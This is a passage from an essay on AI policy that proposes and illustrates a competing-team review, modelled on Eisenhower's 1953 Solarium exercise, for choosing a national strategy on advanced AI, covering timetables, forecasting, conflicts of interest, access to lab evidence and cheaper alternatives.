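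Waiting is attractive when better evidence is coming, but only if the options will still be available when it arrives. In the earlier worked example, halting at once was worth 58 to the government, against 66.5 if it first got evidence that was right 75% of the time. Suppose the government can get the same evidence by waiting a year, with no other downside, but a halt may be impossible by then. If it is, the government must continue, which is worth 56. Waiting is still the better choice unless the chance of losing the option to halt is above about 81%.

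The result is very different if continuing when alignment is hard is worth −50 instead of 20. Waiting for the evidence is then worth 59.5 if a halt remains possible and only 28 if it doesn't. The government should therefore halt now if the chance of losing that option is more than about 5%. The case for keeping options open depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome would be and how quickly the options might disappear.

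Scher and colleagues give reasons to think the option to halt is already getting weaker. Chips are spreading, training is getting cheaper, and governments may start to build secret facilities. A government that wants to keep this option has to act, for example by finding out where the advanced chips are. Knowing this would also help with export controls and with detecting a rival's dangerous project, so supporters of a halt, a lead or deterrence could all back the effort before anyone chose among those strategies. But a plan that keeps every option open for as long as possible may turn into light regulation by default, because companies will keep building while the government waits.

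### How the list of options could decide the result

None of the five strategies has the government take over the AI companies. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* pointed out that its scenario also omits this, though the United States has legal precedents for it and the companies are unpopular. The commenter doubted that a government could both make a deal with China and leave superintelligence in private hands.

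Leaving out a government takeover of AI companies could change the result even if a takeover is a bad idea. Among the five strategies on the list, binding law is the strictest control over companies that still lets development continue. If a sixth team argued for public ownership, binding law would look like the moderate choice, and its defenders would have to explain why firms that answer to shareholders should build such systems at all. They might have a good answer, since a takeover would give one government a great deal of power. But the judge would hear that answer only if a team had argued for public ownership. Similarly, no team argued for détente in 1953, so nobody had to explain why it was a mistake.

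A sponsor can also include a strategy but word it so that it loses. Suppose the terms of reference tell one team to defend "a pause in American AI development". Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The team would have to defend a plan that MIRI's researchers also reject, and its opponents would win by asking about China. Amodei's warning about authoritarian states is a very strong objection to a unilateral pause, but a much weaker one to an agreement that also binds China, where the teams would argue about whether inspectors could catch cheating. A judge who heard only the case for a unilateral pause might believe that the case for a halt had received a fair hearing.

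## Design of a competing-team review for AI safety

This section illustrates the design with an imaginary review and invented numbers. An American president commissions the review to decide what policy the United States should follow over the next two years on building AI more capable than today's. Five teams each defend one policy: an international halt, paced development under binding law, deterrence, a national lead, or light regulation. A sixth team argues for government ownership of the leading AI companies, because the judges would otherwise never hear the case for it.

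### An eight-week timetable

The review takes 50 people. A panel of five writes the terms of reference, six teams of five develop the strategies, and three judges hear them. Twelve staff handle the evidence, the costings and the paperwork.

| Week | Work | Documents due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The president commissions the review. The panel drafts the question and the list of strategies. | President's letter; draft terms of reference, open to objections |
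| 2 | The panel settles the terms and picks the teams. Members and judges record forecasts. | Final terms of reference; sealed forecasts |
| 3 | Teams and judges read the evidence and ask for more. | Common evidence file |
| 4 | Teams draft their plans. | Ten-page outline from each team, with its main weaknesses |
| 5 | Teams exchange outlines, question one another in writing and finish their plans. | Full plans, with costs, dates and the laws needed |
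| 6 | Teams cross-examine one another in front of the judges. | Transcript; list of agreed and disputed facts |
| 7 | Teams answer the judges' last questions and repeat their forecasts. | Second forecasts; draft decision, for factual corrections |
| 8 | The judges decide and the president replies. | Written decision; president's written reply |

The timetable does not include preparation. Security clearances and agreements with AI companies can take months, so the staff would have to start on them well before the first week. *The National Strategy Playbook* (Smith, Agha and colleagues, 2025), a guide for the British government, similarly recommends that officials line up likely members, contracts and data before ministers have settled the question, and accept that some of this work will be wasted.

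### The question and the teams

The president's own staff could write the terms of reference quickly and know which options the president could carry out, but they also know which one the president prefers. An outside panel is less likely to word a strategy so that it loses, but it may ask for plans that no government could use. In the illustration, the panel writes the terms and publishes its draft for five days so that anyone can object to the wording or propose a missing strategy. If a strategy's best-known supporters don't recognise the version on the list, the panel has described it wrongly. MIRI's researchers, for instance, would not accept a pause that bound only American companies as their proposal.

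The panel can also check how varied the listed strategies are. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, sorts strategies by whether they concentrate AI development or spread it, rely on cooperation or competition, and depend on one country or many. None of the first five strategies combines international cooperation with widely shared development. The AI Futures Project's plan does, since it would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The panel might add a team for it, but every extra team makes the hearings longer, because six teams form 15 pairs for cross-examination and seven form 21.

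The supporters of each strategy nominate three members of its team, and the panel adds a budget specialist and a lawyer. A president who picked every member could quietly give a disliked strategy a weak team. Supporters left to fill the whole team would choose people who argue well, and perhaps nobody who can work out a budget. The personnel plan attached to Eisenhower's 1953 memorandum listed substitutes for every team and noted what each person was good at. A modern panel would need substitutes too, because many people will refuse to leave their jobs for five weeks. The panel should worry if a strategy's first choices keep refusing, or if one team's members are much more senior than another's.

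This arrangement mixes believers with assigned advocates. The experiments support using believers, and Smith and colleagues also want members who "emphatically believe" in their alternative. The two specialists need to believe only in their own figures and legal advice. Believers can fool themselves, and the list of weaknesses is a good place to look for this. A team that lists only problems shared by all six strategies, such as uncertainty about how fast AI will improve, is probably not being candid. The specialists are more likely to be half-hearted, which shows when one won't defend a cost estimate under questioning.

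### Evidence and forecasts

All the teams work from a common evidence file, as Solarium's did. The central staff who compile it might miss things that the teams would find on their own, and they decide what counts as evidence. Smith and colleagues would also give every team the same costing models, and a model that assumed large economic gains from AI would make a halt look expensive from the start. To limit these problems, any team can add a document or challenge an assumption, and the staff pass the addition or challenge to the other teams within a day. If a team relies on a document that its rivals requested but did not receive, the process has gone wrong.

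Before the panel makes its final choice of members, every candidate estimates the probability of about twenty events. Most of the forecasts should be on questions that can be answered within a year, such as whether a safety fix developed for one model will still work on its successor. Recording forecasts takes time, and people may distort them to help their side or to get onto a team. Keeping the forecasts sealed until the hearings are over reduces the temptation. The exercise isn't worth much if most of the estimates are close to 50% or nobody can say how to score a question.

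The teams repeat their forecasts in week seven, and the judges then open the first set and compare the two. Suppose the halt team at first gave the safety fix a 40% chance of working on the next model, and the team defending a national lead gave it 50%. Five weeks later, they give it 25% and 70%. Both teams have read the same file and heard the same witnesses, so their estimates should usually have moved in the same direction. They moved in opposite directions, most likely because each team has been persuading itself of its own case. The judges should then give more weight to the first forecasts.

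In week two, the president and the judges also write down which strategy they would choose if they had to decide that day. If none of them has changed their choice by the end, the review may have been honest, but it probably didn't affect the decision.

### Cross-examination between equals

In the illustration, each pair of teams has two hours to question each other, for a total of 30 hours of hearings over five days. The teams ask the questions because people who have spent weeks on a rival plan know better which weaknesses to ask about. Having the judges or a hired lawyer ask all the questions would be more orderly, but they would lack that knowledge.

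Team B's meeting with junior analysts showed that an unequal contest proves little. Here the teams have the same staff support and send people of similar standing. They can also answer difficult questions in writing by the next morning, so quick thinking counts for less. One of the three judges could read the transcript without attending. If that judge's view is very different from the others', the other two may have been responding to the speakers more than to the arguments, though a single reader provides only weak evidence of this.

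A team that concedes nothing in its five sessions is trying to impress the judges. It is also a bad sign if the judges can say who spoke well but can't list the facts still in dispute.

### The judges and their decision

If the president judges the review, as Eisenhower did, the decision carries weight, but the teams may tailor their cases to the president's known preference. The cyber policy analyst James Andrew Lewis, whom Smith and colleagues cite, thinks Solarium worked partly because Eisenhower knew the subject well enough to challenge the teams and combine their ideas himself. Few presidents will know AI well enough to do the same.

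In the illustration, three judges spend weeks three to five learning the subject. None of them asked for the review or owns shares in an AI company. They then make a decision, which the president must accept or refuse in writing, with a reason. The judges also state which value judgement their decision depends on. For example, they might choose paced development and add that they would have chosen a halt if they gave more weight to future generations. The president can then disagree with their values without disputing their facts. The separation between the judges and the president has failed if the president's staff see the draft before the teams do, or if the judges start asking what the White House would accept.

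The written decision states the chosen strategy, the main proposals rejected from each losing plan, and the events that would reopen the question. A vaguer document would be easier to agree on and would offend fewer people whose help the president needs. There is also good reason to keep some rejections secret, since China would have less reason to fear sabotage if the United States announced that it had ruled it out. Those rejections can go in a secret annex, as long as the officials who must carry out the strategy can read it.

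Smith and colleagues also want the decision to record the rejected options. But before the final choice, they would have officials combine the teams' proposals into three "pathways" for public debate. This makes sense for a national strategy covering five different problems, because the answer to one can rule out an answer to another. A review of a single question doesn't need this step, which could blur the differences between options that the teams were meant to keep clear. If all six teams can read the decision as a victory, those differences have already been blurred.

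### Authority, secrecy and breadth

In their October 2025 paper on Solarium, Smith and colleagues did not settle where a modern review should get its authority, how open it should be, or how small teams could draw on a wide enough range of people. They planned to test their answers in a pilot on one or two policy problems.

Their playbook gives provisional answers. The prime minister would commission the teams and order every department in writing to cooperate, and the next spending review would depend on the outcome. A new strategy office would run the process, and a new parliamentary committee would scrutinise it. The link to the spending review is probably the strongest part of the proposal, because departments take an exercise more seriously when it can change their budgets. An American president has less of this power because Congress controls spending. The illustrative review would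 therefore be stronger if leaders of both parties in Congress jointly sponsored it, though they might take weeks to agree on the question.

Secrecy protected the 1953 teams from lobbying and let officials speak freely. An AI review would also need some secrecy, because the evidence would include intelligence on China and companies' trade secrets. But a halt or a government takeover would affect nearly everyone, and the public would have little reason to accept either from a secret panel. Smith and colleagues would normally publish members' names, except on sensitive teams, and a one-page summary of every alternative. The AI review could do the same while keeping the evidence file closed. Publishing names does expose members to lobbying, and if a member softens a position after being attacked in the press, outside pressure is probably part of the reason.

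Breadth is harder to achieve. Solarium's organisers tried and failed to bring in outside experts such as economists, according to Smith and colleagues. Five people can't represent everyone a strategy would affect, and a team of fifteen would spend its time negotiating internally. The playbook suggests focus groups for each team. Witnesses may work better for AI, because a nurse or a chip engineer can tell a team in an afternoon what it has overlooked, although the team still decides whether to take the advice.

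No report of a pilot seems to have appeared by late 2026. The Blavatnik School of Government, which hosts the fellowship behind both documents, lists the playbook and later work on its website, but no trial of rival teams. In Civil Service World's *Shifts and ruptures*, Jenny Bates, who held the fellowship next, said her team was "ruthlessly stealing" from the playbook for a strategy on the world economy, and described scenarios, workshops and published drafts. Her policy options were "a bit like Lego bricks" to be combined into a strategy, which is nearly the opposite of making them compete. The evidence for the design therefore still comes from the 1953 exercise and the mixed experience of its imitators.

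### Experts with a stake

The government could not easily staff the review without experts from the companies that the review might restrain. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* estimates that only a handful of people in the US government understood the issue in 2025. There are probably more now, but not enough to staff six teams. Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, an opinion piece, argues that nearly all the leading research teams trace their origins to two organisations. If so, even experts from competing companies may share unexamined assumptions.

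Canada's recent experience shows the problem in a mild form. Its government set up a task force with members from industry, academia and civil society, who consulted their networks on assigned themes, according to ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*. Hemmadi's *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry* reported that members called for billions of dollars in new programmes and for changes in how the government buys from and supports AI firms. They may have been right, but they had themes to cover, such as research and talent, instead of rival strategies to defend, so nobody had the job of arguing that the money would be better spent elsewhere.

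In the illustrative review, company employees can serve as advocates and witnesses but not as judges or evidence staff. Everyone declares their salary, shares, grants and job offers. When a company's researcher testifies about its safety methods, a researcher from a competitor testifies too. These rules reduce conflicts of interest but don't remove them. Employees may be unable to sell shares in a private company, and someone on leave expects to go back. Independent researchers often depend on funding from a few foundations with strong views. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave teams that didn't understand the technology, so the judges will have to discount what some of the best-informed people tell them.

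### Evidence inside the laboratories

The companies also hold much of the evidence. In September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They promised internal risk reviews and outside audits, and their boards will independently review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*). Useful documents should therefore soon exist, but the promise to show an audit to a company's own board does not extend to six rival teams. The accord also creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

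Outside scientists can't easily replace this evidence with their own. Lawfare quotes an estimate that private companies invest roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers computing power and data. Comparing one small programme with a whole industry exaggerates the gap, but no university could repeat the largest companies' experiments.

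The staff could begin by asking each company for a list of every safety test it has run in the past year, without the results. The teams would then choose which results to see. This would make it harder for a company to share only its successes, because the teams would know which tests it had run and could draw conclusions from a refusal. One member of each team could read the most sensitive results on the company's premises and take away only notes that the company has checked for trade secrets.

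A company could still leave tests off the list or refuse to take part. Congress could pass a law compelling it to cooperate, but is unlikely to do so within eight weeks. A company may also have an innocent reason to refuse, such as a test result that would help someone build a weapon. The evidence staff should be suspicious if companies supply long reports on questions no team has asked.

### AI models as drafters

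The teams would almost certainly want to use AI models to summarise documents and draft their plans. But the companies that make these models have a direct interest in the result. A team might use Anthropic's model to assess a law that Anthropic's chief executive proposed, or OpenAI's model to judge whether the government should take over OpenAI. Even if the models' output were unbiased, the losing teams would have grounds to suspect bias.

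A less obvious danger is that six teams relying on the same model could easily produce similar, cautious plans. BlueDot used Claude to break AI risks into scenarios and suggest remedies for each step. The process leaned heavily towards small fixes, and the results often amounted to "muddle through doing generally good things". That was one person's experience, and newer models may do better.

Summaries carry a similar risk. After Canada's task force reported, ChatGPT produced the *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (2026), which found "a striking level of consensus" on what was wrong and narrower differences on what to do. This may be accurate, but judges in a competing-team review need to see the differences, and they could not tell from a summary whether a model had omitted or understated some of them.

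Jenny Bates's team handled part of the problem by choosing the documents that went into its language model, rather than relying on what the model had learned elsewhere (Civil Service World describes the method). The model's interpretation of those documents could still be biased. To check for this, the review could also give the same task to models from two companies and compare the answers, or swap the companies' names in a document to see whether the assessment changes. A capable model may recognise a company from other details, so passing the swap test doesn't prove that it is neutral.

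The review needs a separate rule for confidential data, because no company will want its secret test results on a competitor's servers. The staff could run a model on government computers, though it might be less capable than the best commercial ones. Whichever model a team uses, a named member should be responsible for each claim and answer questions about it without AI help. Members who can't explain their own plan at the hearings have probably delegated too much of it to AI.

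### No single authority

An American president can tighten export controls alone, needs Congress for a licensing law, and can't order China to do anything. A plan that assumes everyone will cooperate will therefore look better than it is. In the illustration, each team divides its plan into what the president can do alone, what needs Congress, what needs the companies, and what needs other governments. It also explains what it would do if Congress, the companies, or other governments each refused. A small group of former diplomats and company executives plays these outside parties and responds to the plans in week five. The group may guess wrong about Beijing, but it can still identify a plan that has no answer to an obvious refusal.

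Sharing the sponsorship might help. Bates had three British departments "kind of sponsoring" her project, which meant they agreed that someone should look at the question. Few rival companies or governments would go further and promise in advance to follow the answer, but they might agree to send observers, who would at least learn which American proposals were serious.

### Strategies that go out of date

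The decision could be obsolete within months, so it needs an expiry date and a list of events that would reopen it sooner. The list needs entries more specific than "significant progress in AI", such as a company's report that its model had trained a more capable successor without human help, or a trial in which inspectors failed to find more than a fifth of the hidden chips.

A long list would reopen the decision too often. Suppose there are four such events, and each independently has a 5% chance of happening in any month. The chance of at least one within six months is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, so a government with that list would probably have to reconsider before it had passed a law. It can reduce the disruption by recalling only the teams whose case has changed and giving them two weeks. Someone outside the winning team should watch for the events, because the team's members will tend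 to find reasons to deny that one has happened. Smith and colleagues suggest checking a national strategy every six to twelve months, with extra meetings when needed. For AI, the extra meetings would probably matter more than the scheduled ones.

Whichever strategy wins, the judges could also order some spending that keeps options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND paper that recommends this approach, which it calls "Freedom of Action" and which includes emergency plans and technology for verifying agreements. The judges should say which options the money is meant to protect and for how long.

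### When a company is the sponsor

An AI company has an advantage over a government because it already holds its own test results and can carry out many of its decisions the next day. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, OpenAI's chief executive told employees about three proposals for safe development that the industry has discussed. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips used to train AI. Because a company controls only its own conduct, assigning a team to each of these proposals might be less useful than asking whether to train its next model now, delay it until certain tests succeed, or stop.

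Conflicts of interest are worse here because nearly everyone at the company gains if it grows. Outsiders should make up most of the team that argues for stopping, and the judges should be board members without shares or people from outside the company. Boards that signed the White House accord have already agreed to review auditors' reports, so they would have some of the evidence. But directors who answer to shareholders may not feel free to choose a strategy that ruins the company. The company could promise in advance to publish the decision, with trade secrets removed. If none of the strategies under review would cost the company money, or if it publishes only the conclusion, it probably held the review for publicity.

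### When a foundation is the sponsor

A foundation that makes grants faces a different question, such as how to divide $100 million among alignment research, work on inspections and campaigns for a halt. It can fund several approaches instead of choosing one. It should still ask the teams what they would do with the last $10 million, because otherwise each team will just argue that its own approach is important. The foundation has no secret evidence to share, so teams of three could probably finish in four weeks.

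Most of the available experts may already receive the foundation's money or hope to. The winning team's friends will get grants, which gives advocates a strong reason to work hard and to exaggerate. Advocates may also avoid telling the foundation that its past grants were a mistake. The foundation could guarantee existing grants for two years whatever the result, and choose judges it has never funded. In a small field such judges may be hard to find, and those available may know little about the subject. The foundation should be suspicious if every team proposes a budget close to the size of the foundation's usual grants.

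### Two cheaper options

The illustrative review takes about 275 person-weeks, or roughly $1.4 million at $5,000 per person-week. That is a small sum for a government, but the review also takes 30 experts away from other work for five weeks, and some of them would otherwise be doing safety research. A standing red team or an adversarial collaboration costs much less per question.

| | Work per question | Time needed | What the sponsor gets |
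|---|---|---|---|
| Competing-team review | About 275 person-weeks | Eight weeks, plus preparation | A choice between costed plans |
| Standing red team of five | About 16 person-weeks | Days or weeks | The flaws in one plan |
| Adversarial collaboration | About 30 person-weeks, plus organisers | About eight weeks | The facts behind a disagreement, and tests that might settle it |

The red team's figure is based on 16 exercises a year, the pace of the British defence ministry's challenge unit. The collaboration's figure is a rough calculation from the hours typical participants spent on the 2023 AI risk project.

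A competing-team review isn't especially slow. Canada's task force had only 30 days, according to Digital Journal's *Canada launches AI Task Force with 30-day sprint for national strategy*, but the commission behind Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) ran from October 2025 to June 2026. Of the three methods, only a red team could respond to a new model in the week it came out. But a red team needs a plan to attack, and after a few years its members may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues they know well. An adversarial collaboration is useful if the choice depends on one or two disputed facts, but it doesn't give the sponsor a plan.

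A government that can afford all three could combine them. While waiting months for security clearances, it could run an adversarial collaboration on the main factual disputes and add the results to the evidence file. The red team could then attack the judges' draft in week seven, while the judges can still change it.
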